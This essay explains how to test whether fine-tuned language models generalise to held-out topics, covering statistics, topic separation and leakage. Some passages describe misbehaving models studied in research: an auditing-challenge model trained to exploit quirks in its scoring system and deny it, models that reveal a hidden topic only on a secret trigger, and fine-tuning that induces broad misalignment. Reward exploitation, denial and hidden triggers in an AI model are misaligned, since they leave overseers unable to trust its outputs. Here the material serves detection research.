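# Testing whether a trained behaviour carries over to topics left out of training

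## What a held-out-topic test compares

Fine-tuning means taking a language model already trained on a very large body of text and training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard way of adapting a model to a particular task.

Researchers often fine-tune a model to teach it a behaviour, such as writing statements that a divided group can accept, answering survey questions in the same proportions as the public, or reporting what its own fine-tuning was about. The training examples cover only a limited list of topics, and a held-out-topic test checks whether the behaviour carries over to others. The researchers leave some topics out of the fine-tuning data, train the model, and compare its results on the topics included in training with its results on those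 left out.

Two different kinds of learning look the same on familiar topics. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model at DeepMind to read a small group's opinions on a political question and write a statement the group would endorse. Suppose such a model does well on a question about a sugar tax. It may have learnt to find what the opinions it is given have in common, or it may have learnt which compromises on food taxes people tend to like, which would help it little with questions about the railways. Testing it on more questions about food taxes won't show which it has learnt.

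*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a language model whose training data included sentences that follow a fixed rule. The sentence frames stayed the same between training and testing, but the names in them could change. At one dose of these sentences, the model got all 300 test prompts right when the names came from the training pool, but only 75.7% right when the names were new. At a lower dose, it again scored 100% on the old names, and 90.3% on new ones. Names aren't topics, but new names play the same part here as held-out topics. A test using only the old names would have missed the difference between the two doses, because the model scored perfectly at both.

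### Three sets of questions

Bakker and colleagues had 2,922 debate questions, which they sorted into 110 topic clusters before setting some whole clusters aside. Their split leaves three groups of questions that are easy to mix up:

- training items, the 2,320 questions that the model learnt from;
- new items on seen topics, 300 questions that the model never met, from clusters that it did meet;
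- items on unseen topics, 302 questions from the clusters set aside.

Bakker and colleagues call questions on the training topics "within-distribution" and questions on held-out topics "out-of-distribution". Researchers who study arguments and opinions in text tend to use "in-topic" and "cross-topic" instead.

The test should compare scores on the unseen topics with scores on the 300 new items on seen topics, because these two sets are meant to differ only in whether the model has met the topic in training. If the comparison used training items instead, the model would have met both the topic and the exact question, and nobody could tell which of the two caused a difference in scores.

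A model's performance on a question can depend heavily on whether that exact question was in its training data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives a way to measure this effect for a single example, by training many models on random portions of the same data and comparing the average performance on that example of models that trained on it and models that didn't. Any difference comes from the presence of that one example, since the topic doesn't change.

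Ordinary fine-tuning can also help less on new questions than on training questions when no topic has been held out. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to reproduce the spread of answers that a panel of 100 people gave to questions from the game show *Family Feud*, and scored it by the distance between the model's spread and the panel's. Fine-tuning cut that distance by 14 percentage points on the training questions but by only 7 on new questions from the same collection. A researcher who compared unseen topics with training questions would count this 7-point gap as a failure to carry over to new topics. The size of this error varies. On a set of multiple-choice political questions, Jo's average distances were 0.12 for training questions and 0.13 for new ones.

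Scores can drop a lot on held-out topics even when the comparison is with new examples from familiar topics. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, trained classifiers on top of eight older, small language models to decide whether an argument was for, against or neutral towards a topic such as gun control. Scores were on average 11 points lower on arguments about held-out topics than on new arguments about familiar ones. Waldis and colleagues see topic-specific vocabulary as a main reason. The drop was half a point for part-of-speech tagging, where a sentence's topic matters much less.

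### Three quantities

T is the trained model's score, U is the same model's score before fine-tuning, and "seen" always means new items on topics included in training. Researchers can compute three things from these scores.

Training effect on unseen topics = T(unseen) − U(unseen)

Topic gap = T(seen) − T(unseen)

Difference in training effects = [T(seen) − U(seen)] − [T(unseen) − U(unseen)]

Measuring how much training changes a model's behaviour on unseen topics shows whether anything carried over at all, and doesn't require testing on seen topics. Goel and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model name the hidden topic of its own fine-tuning, using 4,660 topics for training and holding out 100. On the held-out topics, the model scored 4.76 on a five-point scale with the add-on and 1.21 without it. Goel and colleagues could therefore rule out that the add-on had merely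 memorised its training topics.

Most people who say that a model does "just as well" on new topics are referring to the topic gap. It describes how the finished model behaves, which may be all that matters to someone who only wants to use the model. But it can't show how much of the training carried over, because it leaves out how the model behaved before training. The difference in training effects takes that earlier behaviour into account.

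Here is an invented case. The score is the percentage of responses that show the trained behaviour.

| | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20% | 40% |
| Trained model | 60% | 60% |
| Training effect | 40 points | 20 points |

Training raised the score on seen topics from 20 to 60 and the score on unseen topics from 40 to 60. The topic gap after training is therefore 0, but the difference in training effects is 40 − 20 = 20 points. Half of the effect carried over to the unseen topics. Someone who looked only at the trained model's scores would wrongly conclude that all of it had.

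The difference in training effects also equals the topic gap minus the gap that the untrained model already had. In the example, that is 0 − (20 − 40) = 20. The two figures agree only when the untrained model scores the same on both sets, which readers can't check if a report gives only the trained model's scores. The name experiment above, from *Copying Before Suppression*, shows a smaller discrepancy. A model trained without the special sentences scored 21.7% on the old names and 28.3% on the new. After training at the higher dose, the gap was 24.3 points, while the difference in training effects was 30.9 points.

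A starting difference can also make it look as if an effect failed to carry over when it did. Suppose the untrained model scores 50% on seen topics and 30% on unseen ones, and training lifts both by 30 points. The trained model still scores 20 points lower on unseen topics because they were harder from the beginning, but the whole effect of training carried over. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models perform on new kinds of data, gives a similar example using photographs of wheat fields. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the plants grow close together, so a model trained on European fields might do worse on North American ones even if what it learned carried over fully.

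*WILDS*'s preferred remedy is to hold the test items fixed and vary the training. On the wheat photographs, a model trained on a mixture that included the test region scored 63.3, and one trained without that region scored 49.6. Difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point gap, since both models were tested on the same kind of field. For fine-tuning, this would mean training a second model with the held-out topics put back in, which requires plenty of examples on those topics. Where those examples don't exist, *WILDS* uses the ordinary comparison, which is safer when there are many domains and the ones used for training are chosen at random.

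Comparing the untrained model's scores across topics is a quicker but imperfect way to check for unequal difficulty. If the untrained model never shows the behaviour, it scores zero on every topic, so comparing its scores doesn't help identify which topics are harder to learn.

The difference in training effects, a design known in econometrics as difference-in-differences, rests on a further assumption. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses this design to measure memorisation in language models, by comparing the change in performance on data a model trained on with the change on held-out data. The estimate is sound only if both sets would have changed equally without the training in question. For topics, this means assuming that if the seen topics had also been left out of training, their scores would have risen by as many points as scores on the unseen topics did. That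 is a fairly strong assumption when one set starts at 20% and the other at 40%, because twenty points may be easier to gain from one starting score than from the other.

This is why "half carried over" is true only on a scale of plain percentage points. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, study fine-tuning on narrow data that causes bad behaviour elsewhere, and they too score the trained and untrained model on the same items from outside the training domain. But they divide each rise by the room that was left for it:

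(T − U) / (1 − U)

For the example, this formula gives an effect of 40/80 = 0.50 on seen topics and 20/60 = 0.33 on unseen ones, so two thirds carried over. On a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the share is about 46%. All three calculations show a loss, but its size varies. Domingues and colleagues report the raw differences alongside their adjusted ones, which seems sensible.

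Partial carry-over like this is probably normal. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for each pair of domains, behaviour in the training domain and behaviour in the other domain fall roughly along one line on the probit scale. This line stays much the same across model families and sizes when fine-tuning changes every layer of the model. If so, how much carries over depends largely on the pair of domains. Jo found something similar when fine-tuning on one survey topic at a time and testing on the others. Nearly every pair of topics showed an improvement over the untrained model, but the amounts varied, and one of the largest gains was from questions about politics to questions about trust in institutions. A yes-or-no answer to "does it generalise?" therefore leaves out most of what the experiment could have shown.

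### Chance, and the words for it

All of these scores come from samples, so another 300 questions would have given slightly different figures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares image classifiers on an old test set and a newly collected one. It divides any drop in score into sampling error, the effect of real differences between the two sets, and the effect of past tuning to the old one. The sampling error in an accuracy figure is at most about one percentage point either way with 10,000 images, but about five and a half with 300 questions and a score near 60%.

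Statistical tests are designed to deal with this. The definitions of the four terms below follow *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here usually that the true topic gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from that claim as the observed one, if the claim and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less and call anything higher a null result. A 95% confidence interval is the range of gap sizes that the test would not reject at that cut-off. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. Power is the probability, calculated before data collection, that the test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists.

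Suppose a trained model scores 60% on 300 new items from seen topics and 55% on 300 items from unseen topics. If each item counts as independent evidence, which is a generous assumption, the 5-point gap has a p-value of about 0.21 and is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +13 points. If the true gap were 5 points, a test of this size would have about a one in four chance of detecting it.

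A p-value is calculated by assuming that the gap is zero, so a p-value of 0.21 does not mean there is a 21% chance that the gap is zero. People often get this wrong, including people who teach it. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group (*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*).

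Researchers disagree about what it means when a trained model does about as well on unseen topics as on seen ones. Some conclude that the behaviour generalises. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), for example, takes a text classifier's comparable results on known and unknown topics as proof that it can handle new content. Others argue that held-out topics are seldom separate enough from the training data for the comparison to be valid, a worry that *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) raises about tests of whether two texts share an author. A third view, based on a general argument by Greenland and colleagues, is that a non-significant difference is not evidence of sameness, because the same data are also compatible with many non-zero differences.

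## The view that similar results on unseen topics show generalisation

A model can often answer a new question on a familiar topic by reusing arguments and compromises from its training. It has much less to reuse on an unseen topic, so unseen topics are a harder test.

On this view, if the trained behaviour depended on content specific to the training topics, the model should score worse on topics where that content is of little use than on the training topics. If it scores about as well, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on that content and will probably carry over to other topics too.

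Similar results on unseen topics are some evidence of generalisation, because some models do score lower on them, as the classifiers trained by Waldis and colleagues did.

A model that relied on topic-specific content could still score the same on unseen topics if those topics happened to be easier by the right amount. This could explain the result of a single experiment, but it is less convincing when several teams get similar results with different tasks, models and ways of choosing topics, as they have with consensus statements, survey answers and models that review their own work.

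### Consensus statements

Bakker and colleagues ran an early version of this test and made the split carefully. They wrote 152 questions by hand and gave them as examples to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, which generated 3,500 more. After they removed unsuitable questions, 2,922 remained.

To sort these questions into topics, they first deleted phrases that many of them shared, such as "should the government". An existing program then turned each question into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings got similar numbers. They grouped the embeddings with k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each question to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its questions, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Bakker and colleagues tried between 5 and 300 clusters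 and looked for the number that separated the questions best. They give this number as 110 in the main text and 125 in the appendix, without explaining the difference.

They then picked clusters at random until they had at least 300 questions to hold out. They made 1,000 such splits and kept the one in which the held-out clusters were, on average, about as far apart as the remaining ones. This should prevent one set from covering a much narrower range of subjects than the other. The 302 questions in the final unseen set come from only 14 topics.

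Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla on consensus statements that people had rated highly, and trained a second model to predict how much a person with a given opinion would agree with a given statement. The combined system writes 16 statements and picks the one with the highest predicted average agreement in the group.

For the main comparison with human writing, groups of four people wrote their opinions on a question. Each person then rated how much they agreed with three of the system's statements and with the other members' opinions. The table gives the system's win rates, meaning how often people rated its statements higher, with 95% confidence intervals.

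| Comparison | New questions on seen topics | Questions on unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average opinion | 78% (75 to 80) | 76% (74 to 79) |
| Best statement against best opinion | 65% (61 to 69) | 59.5% (56 to 63) |

Bakker and colleagues call these rates similar and conclude that the model generalises "without apparent loss of performance". That fairly describes the averages, which differ by 2 points, but it fits the best-against-best comparison less well. A win rate of 50% would mean that people had no preference, so the system's lead fell by more than a third, from 15 points to 9.5. The main text and appendices include no test of the difference between seen and unseen topics, although the published intervals allow a rough one.

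The appendices contain a separate analysis of the unseen topics, which compares the finished system with simpler ones and gives some support to the conclusion. Preferences are measured in log-odds, where 0 means no preference. On seen topics, people preferred the finished system to a version without the selection step by 0.12, and preferred that version to an untuned Chinchilla with three worked examples in its prompt by 0.40. On unseen topics, the two figures were 0.26 and 0.35. Adding each pair gives the finished system a total advantage over the untuned model of about 0.52 on seen topics and 0.61 on unseen ones. Training therefore seems to have had at least as large an effect on the unseen topics, though the figures come from separate analyses and are only roughly comparable.

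The groups in this comparison with simpler systems also differed in size, with five members for seen topics and four for unseen topics, so a statement on an unseen topic had fewer people to satisfy. Disagreement was also less common on unseen topics, where at least one member dissented from the rest in 37.1% of cases, compared with 50.6% on seen topics. Smaller groups explain part of this, because each extra person is another chance for someone to disagree. But if people take sides independently of each other, going from five members to four can lower the share by at most 8.3 points. The actual fall was 13.5 points, so the rest must come from the questions, the participants or chance.

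The comparison with human opinions avoids the first problem because all of its groups had four members. The second problem probably has little effect on this comparison. On seen topics, the system's best statement beat the best human opinion 66% of the time on divisive questions and 63% of the time on others, so even a 13.5-point drop in the share of divisive questions would lower the overall win rate by less than half a point.

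Perhaps the best reason to expect carry-over comes from an experiment on seen topics alone. Bakker and colleagues left some group members' opinions out of the prompt without telling anyone. The people left out agreed less with the resulting statements, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), but their ratings of the writing quality hardly differed. So the system does use the opinions in its prompt, and it receives opinions with every question, whatever the topic. This is direct evidence about how the system works, which similar win rates can't provide. But it doesn't rule out that the system also relies on what it learned about particular topics.

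### Survey answers

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how different groups of Americans answer survey questions. The prompt names a group, such as Republicans or people living in the South, and the model gives a probability for each possible answer.

The training questions came from the American Trends Panel, a series of numbered Pew Research Center surveys called waves. Suh and colleagues used 3,229 questions from waves 61 to 132, leaving out any wave already in OpinionQA, a collection of about 500 contentious questions from 14 waves. They tested the models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

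They scored the models by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into another. Suppose a question has three ordered answers, "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not likely". The public splits 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model predicts 30%, 30% and 40%. To correct the prediction, 20% of the answers have to move two places, so the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. In general, where F(i) is the share of answers up to and including option i,

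Distance = sum over all options i of |F(i) for people − F(i) for the model|

In the example, this is |0.5 − 0.3| + |0.8 − 0.6| + |1 − 1| = 0.4. If the model had predicted 30%, 50% and 20% instead, the distance would be only 0.2, since the misplaced answers are one place away. A measure based only on the top answer would rate the two predictions as equally bad, since both get the most popular answer wrong.

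A distance such as 0.1 means little by itself, so Suh and colleagues give two reference values. The upper value is the distance for a guess that gives every answer the same probability. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models did worse than this with at least one form of prompt. The lower value is the distance to expect from sampling alone, which they estimated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the real respondents and measuring how far each sample's answers lay from the original ones.

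| | Pew, before training | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

The even guess scores 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, while the human samples score 0.031 and 0.033. Before training, Llama-2-7B was hardly better than the even guess. Training reduced the gap between each model and the human samples by 41% to 49% on the Pew questions and by 47% to 51% on the General Social Survey, so the benefit was no smaller on another institution's survey.

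These figures show that training helped on questions from new surveys, but not whether it helped less than it would have on new questions from the training waves. Suh and colleagues give no score for such questions, so a topic gap can't be calculated from their main results. They do compare seen and unseen groups of people. For Llama-2-7B, training removed on average 46.7% of the distance for the 22 groups in the training data, and 44.7% for age groups that were not in it.

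Some of the "unseen" topics also appear in training. Suh and colleagues list "Gender and leadership" as the subject of both wave 36, which they used for testing, and wave 131, which they used for training. Wave 82, also used for testing, is the 2021 edition of Pew's Global Attitudes survey, and the 2022 and 2023 editions are in the training data. These two test waves hold 124 of the 494 questions in the list, or about a quarter. Several other subjects have different names but look similar. For example, the test set has "Privacy and surveillance" and "Race in America", and the training set has "Americans and their data" and "Racial attitudes, modern family". Guns seem to be absent from the training list, though.

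If topic-specific content mattered a lot, the models should have improved most on the repeated subjects. Suh and colleagues' separate results for each wave allow a rough check. (The figures for Llama-3-70B can't be used because they are identical, apparently by mistake, to those in a table of results by group.) On average across waves, Llama-2-13B improved by 0.077 on the two repeated subjects and 0.066 on the other twelve, and Mistral-7B improved by 0.070 and 0.053. Llama-2-7B improved slightly less on the repeated subjects, by 0.065 compared with 0.069. On guns, all three models improved by about 0.05, which is less than usual but still a clear gain. Two waves are too few to settle much, but familiar subjects don't seem to account for most of the improvement.

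A similar project does include tests closer to and further from the training data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 170 published experiments for training and 40 others for testing. On the 40 unseen experiments, ordinary fine-tuning cut LLaMA3-8B's Wasserstein distance from 0.219 to 0.153. They also held out some questions put to participants while training on others from the same experiments. On these held-out questions, the distance fell from 0.224 to 0.125.

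After training, the model was closer to the human answers on new questions in familiar experiments than in unseen experiments, but the human answers were also easier to match in the familiar ones. Resampling the participants gave a distance of 0.086 for the new questions in familiar experiments and 0.125 for the unseen experiments. Measured against those values, training closed about 72% of the distance in familiar experiments and 70% in unseen ones. These similar percentages are good evidence that the training carried over, which the raw scores alone would not have shown.

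Kolluri and colleagues also held out some experimental conditions, such as one version of a news headline, while training on answers to the same question under other conditions. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, below the resampling value of 0.090. Performance on unseen experiments looks poor by comparison. Whether performance appears to drop on unseen material therefore depends on how familiar the comparison items are.

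Whether fine-tuning appears to generalise also depends on which score the researchers use. The ability to match a distribution of answers carried over to the unseen experiments, but the same fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of predictions about individual people in those experiments from 70.3% to 69.1%. Kolluri and colleagues point out that a model that reproduces the full spread of answers can make larger errors about individuals than one that always predicts the average.

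### Models that review their own answers

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, gave a model a second "personality" to report on its faults. They trained a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers a question. Switching it on makes the model review its answer and end with a pass or fail verdict. The topics here are eleven kinds of misconduct, including flattering the user, making up statistics and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules.

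Their main test used a copy of a model that Anthropic designed as a challenge for auditors. The model is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented quirks in its scoring system and deny doing so. One quirk is a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. Half of the test answers exploited such quirks and half were clean, so a reviewer that passed everything would score 50%, which is what the altered model scored before the new training.

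Dietz and colleagues then trained two variants, one on all eleven topics and the other on the seven that remained after they removed the four closest to exploiting a scoring system. Both scored 96.0%.

Dietz and colleagues take this as evidence that the reviewer learned a general ability to report honestly. The rise from 50% to 96.0% does suggest that a lot of what it learned carried over to a kind of fault missing from training. The tie between the two variants is harder to interpret, because they differed in more than their topics. The eleven-topic variant trained on 3,153 examples of answers from the ordinary Llama model. The seven-topic variant trained on 1,961 examples of answers from the altered model, which also produced the test answers. Practice on that model's answers may have helped enough to make up for a loss from the missing topics. To measure that loss, the researchers would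 have needed to remove the four topics and keep everything else the same.

The tie also depends on how the variants were trained and scored. Dietz and colleagues trained each variant once, tried two to four wordings of the instruction to review, and reported the result from the best one. Among variants that learned from the altered model's answers, the wording changed accuracy by up to 9 points, but for the eleven-topic variant it changed accuracy by no more than one point. So choosing the best wording probably helped the seven-topic variant more.

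Overall accuracy can also hide differences in behaviour. Dietz and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of the method that needs less compute, in which the extra weights stay off while the model reads the answer under review. The overall scores were still fairly close, at 84.8% with eleven topics and 87.3% with seven. But the eleven-topic variant missed more faults, catching 78.0% of the faulty answers compared with 96.6% for the seven-topic variant. The seven-topic variant raised more false alarms, correctly passing 78.0% of the clean answers compared with 91.5% for the eleven-topic variant.

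Dietz and colleagues made a more direct comparison with two smaller models, Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-14b. They trained reviewers on different selections of topics, then compared accuracy on new examples of those topics with accuracy on the topics left out. For Qwen3-14b, accuracy was 93.9% on the trained topics and 90.6% on the left-out topics. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, which scored 88.2% and 81.0% respectively.

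They conclude that the method generalises quite well, and better than the probe. The reviewer does have a smaller topic gap. Its error rate rose by 3.3 points on unseen topics, from 6.1% to 9.4%, while the probe's rose by 7.2 points, from 11.8% to 19.0%. But the proportional increases are similar, at about 54% for the reviewer and 61% for the probe. The reviewer is clearly more accurate than the probe on unseen topics, but it is debatable whether it loses much less accuracy when the topic changes.

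The one clear failure was on made-up statistics, which reviewers were very poor at spotting unless their training had included that topic. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model has an internal record of flattering a user but may have none of inventing a number. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the result. The failure shows that leaving topics out can expose a real limit, which makes the good results on other topics more believable. It also shows that a high average over unseen topics doesn't guarantee a good result on the next one.

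### What the researchers infer

These researchers all set aside whole topics, surveys or kinds of fault before training, and all found that training improved results on that material. This improvement is their best-supported finding, and it doesn't depend on a similarity between scores. A reviewer whose score on the set-aside material rises from 50% to 96% has carried over something it learned, regardless of another reviewer's score.

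The papers draw conclusions that go beyond the similarity itself. Bakker and colleagues compare one system's win rates on two sets of questions, and infer that its performance doesn't drop noticeably on new topics. Suh and colleagues find similar improvements across surveys and groups of people, and infer that such models could help pollsters with questions that nobody has asked yet. They admit that they don't know why the models generalise so well, or when the models might fail to. Dietz and colleagues, who compare two reviewers on the same answers, draw the most ambitious conclusion, that training taught a general skill instead of patterns tied to particular topics. Equal accuracy is only indirect evidence for this claim about how the model works.

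None of these papers reports a statistical test of the difference between seen and unseen topics, or specifies in advance how large a drop would count as a failure. Similarity is judged by eye, usually from an average. An average can hide changes in individual categories, as it does in *Four Shades of Life Sciences*. Its classifier sorts health texts into four styles, and scored 0.88 overall on the standard test set and 0.89 on a set with three unknown topics. But the score for texts in a popular style fell from 0.83 to 0.75 and the score for disinformation from 0.89 to 0.83, while the score for alternative medicine rose from 0.84 to 0.96.

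Jo found that training on one survey topic nearly always helped on the others. Suh and colleagues would probably call this generalisation, but Jo takes it as a sign that the topics weren't independent, because some questions about religion, for example, are also about politics or gender.

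## How topics are separated, and the view that they often are not

Whether Jo or Suh and colleagues have the better reading depends on how different the survey topics were. That is hard to judge because topics have no natural boundaries. A question about a sugar tax, for example, belongs under food, health and taxation. Someone who holds out "health" may leave this question in the training data under "taxation", and so train the model on a topic they meant to exclude.

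One view is that topics are seldom separate enough, so a good score on an unseen topic is weak evidence that the behaviour carries over until someone has checked the training data. The risk depends on how the researchers divided the topics.

### Labels that already exist

The easiest way to separate topics is to use labels that came with the data. Waldis and colleagues used a collection of 25,492 arguments on eight topics, where each topic is the query used to collect its arguments. Jo used Pew's survey waves, as Suh and colleagues did, and sorted them into eight topics: COVID-19, the environment, gender, politics, religion, trust in institutions, technology, and the culture surrounding technology.

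These labels usually make sense to a reader because people chose them. But they chose them to organise a search or a survey, and had no particular reason to keep the topics from overlapping. For example, Jo's "technology" covers artificial intelligence and large technology companies, while "culture surrounding technology" covers social media and online dating. Labels also don't show how different two topics are, so training on one of these technology topics and testing on the other counts the same as training on COVID-19 and testing on gender.

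### Clusters and random draws

Clustering question embeddings, as Bakker and colleagues did, avoids relying on predefined topic categories. But k-means produces as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the questions fall into natural groups. Questions near the border of a cluster may be separated from their closest neighbours, and asking for more clusters can make this worse. Taxes on sugar and taxes on alcohol might share a cluster when there are 20 but be split when there are 200, in which case one can end up in training while the other counts as unseen.

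Bakker and colleagues matched how spread out the training and held-out sets of clusters were, but this doesn't control how close the held-out clusters are to the training ones. A researcher could control that by also dropping the training clusters nearest to each held-out cluster, which would leave less training data.

Drawing held-out topics at random from a long list is simpler still. Goel and colleagues took their 100 held-out topics from a list of 4,760. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on sets of invented news stories, each set built around one headline, and trained an add-on to recover the headline. They drew 100 test headlines at random from 8,860.

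A random draw usefully makes the held-out topics typical of the list, but a typical topic on a list of thousands has related topics on it. If one of the 100 held-out topics has a single closely related topic among the other 4,759, the chance that a random draw left that related topic in the training set is 4,660/4,759, or about 98%.

In this case the related topics probably didn't matter much. Learning to say "basketball" helps little when the hidden topic is "ice hockey". The language model that graded the answers could give some credit for a near miss, but with an average score of 4.76 out of 5, few answers could have been near misses.

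Goel and colleagues also tested changes that went beyond choosing different topics from the list. Each fine-tuned model mentioned its hidden topic only when a message opened with a secret code. When they replaced the code with an invisible character, the add-on still scored 4.66, or 4.58 with the character at a random position. But an add-on trained on one experiment was "essentially useless" on the other. What the add-on learned therefore carried over to new topics and new triggers within the same task, but hardly at all to a different task. Testing only on the 100 held-out topics would not have revealed that limit.

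### Removing test questions that match the training data

Domingues and colleagues leave the training data unchanged and remove test questions on the same subjects. For example, if a model was fine-tuned on insecure computer code, a request for malware shouldn't count in their benchmark, EMERGE, as a test of behaviour on other topics, because writing harmful code is close to what the model was trained on.

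The procedure has five steps:

1. Domingues and colleagues collected 3,202 test questions on eight kinds of bad behaviour, with about 400 for each.
2. They gave every question one of 15 subject labels: automotive, career, code, culture, education, finance, health, history, legal, maths, politics, science, security, sports or other. GPT-5 proposed the labels, going by the underlying request, so that a question about a weapon still counts as one about the weapon if it mentions a film. When its confidence was below 0.6, they ran it five times and took the most common label. They then reviewed all 3,202 labels by hand.
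3. They listed the subjects in each of 13 sets of training data. Ten sets had an obvious subject. The other three each teach a behaviour across many subjects, so GPT-5 labelled their examples too, and a single example was enough to put a subject on the list.
4. They removed every test question whose subject was on the list.
5. If fewer than 100 questions remained for a behaviour, they dropped that behaviour for that training set, because the estimate would be too noisy.

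Let E(b) be all the questions for behaviour b, and S(D) the set of subjects found in training data D. The questions that remain are

E(b, D) = { x in E(b) : the subject of x is not in S(D) }

The label "other" is never included in S(D), because it means only that none of the listed subjects clearly applies. The remaining questions show the effect of training on unseen subjects, but without the matching questions there is no topic gap to report.

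How much the rule removes varies a great deal:

| Training data | Questions kept | Behaviours still measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bad career advice | 99.9% | 8 |
| Insecure code | 98.4% | 8 |
| Political opinions | 91.3% | 8 |
| Wrong science answers | 85.9% | 7 |
| Flattery | 53.8% | 5 |
| "Evil" answers | 52.1% | 5 |
| Made-up facts | 49.8% | 5 |

The science set loses a behaviour because most questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are labelled "science", and only 49 remain. The large losses at the bottom occur because even one example on a topic counts. The "evil" set has 4,681 examples, and the three about cars are enough to remove every question about cars.

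A rule this strict can leave almost nothing to test. Domingues and colleagues wanted to check that training on made-up facts had taught the model to make things up about subjects absent from the training data, but only 23 of 400 questions were left. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of making things up rose by 97% of the maximum possible increase. This is a striking result, but they rightly call the check coarse.

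The rule also separates topics less strictly than it appears to, because of the label "other". Adding up the published label counts shows that 1,616 of the 3,202 questions have this label, including every question on discrimination, abuse and hostility to humans. So do 1,475 of the 4,681 "evil" training examples. After the removals, the score for the "evil" set is based on 1,576 questions, all labelled "other". Two texts with this label may have nothing in common, but the procedure doesn't check whether they do.

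A smaller problem is where to draw the borders between the named subjects. The test for a model trained on insecure code leaves out questions labelled "code", but "security" is a separate label for advice about networks, passwords and data protection. By the same counts, 38 questions about dangerous content are labelled "security" and stay in the test. Some readers would say these are on the same topic as insecure code.

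Domingues and colleagues checked whether the uneven removals affect their ranking of eight models. They recalculated the ranking using only the questions kept for every training set, which left five behaviours, and got a rank correlation of 0.905 with the original. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which questions each set lost. But this check also used only "other" questions, so it can't show whether those questions are unrelated to the training data.

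### Topic leakage

Topic leakage means that content from a supposedly unseen topic is present in the training data. The repeated survey subject in Suh and colleagues' data is an obvious example. Less obvious examples include a politician's name, a standard argument or a stock phrase that appears under several topics. Leakage raises scores on unseen topics and so shrinks the topic gap. A model that relies on topic content could then pass a test designed to detect that reliance.

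A program that predicts whether two texts share an author can score well by detecting that they share a topic, so researchers test it on new topics and assume that these overlap little with the training topics. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol and colleagues argue that the topics often do overlap, and that this leakage makes scores misleading and the ranking of programs unstable. They propose using a smaller set of topics that differ from each other as much as possible, although this also makes the dataset smaller. Rankings on these smaller sets varied less between random seeds and between splits.

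There are several ways to look for leakage, and none is enough alone.

**Nearest neighbours.** For each unseen item x, find the most similar training example z:

s(x) = the largest value of cos(x, z) over all training examples z

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The result means little unless it is compared with the similarity between new items on seen topics and the training data. If the median for those items is 0.82, a median of 0.55 for the unseen topics would suggest a real separation, while 0.79 would suggest that holding out topics changed very little. Reading the closest pairs also helps, since two questions can score highly just because both begin "Should the government". If the researchers used embeddings to make the clusters, they should check them with a different embedding model,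 because reusing the same one would make the check partly circular.

**Names and vocabulary.** Waldis and colleagues score how strongly a word belongs to one topic. The odds of word w in topic t are

o(w, t) = (occurrences of w in t) / (occurrences of all other words in t)

and the word's score is the largest value, over all topics, of

log [ o(w, t) / o(w, all topics except t) ]

Suppose "reactor" appears 50 times in 10,000 words about nuclear energy and 5 times in 70,000 words about everything else. The odds ratio is about 70, and the word's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 4.3. A word that is equally common in both sets of text scores 0. To check for leakage, a researcher could list the highest-scoring words for each unseen topic and count how often they occur in the training data.

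Waldis and colleagues found that most of the overlap between training and test data remained even when they held out whole topics. They had models label names of people, places and organisations, and recorded how many of the names in the test had already appeared in training. The share was 65% for familiar topics and 51% for held-out topics. For single words, the figures were 86% and 81%.

A researcher can train a simple classifier to tell seen-topic items from unseen-topic items, then test it on new items. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets are practically the same material. A high score doesn't show that the topics are unrelated, because a classifier can learn to separate closely related topics, such as sugar taxes and alcohol taxes, almost perfectly.

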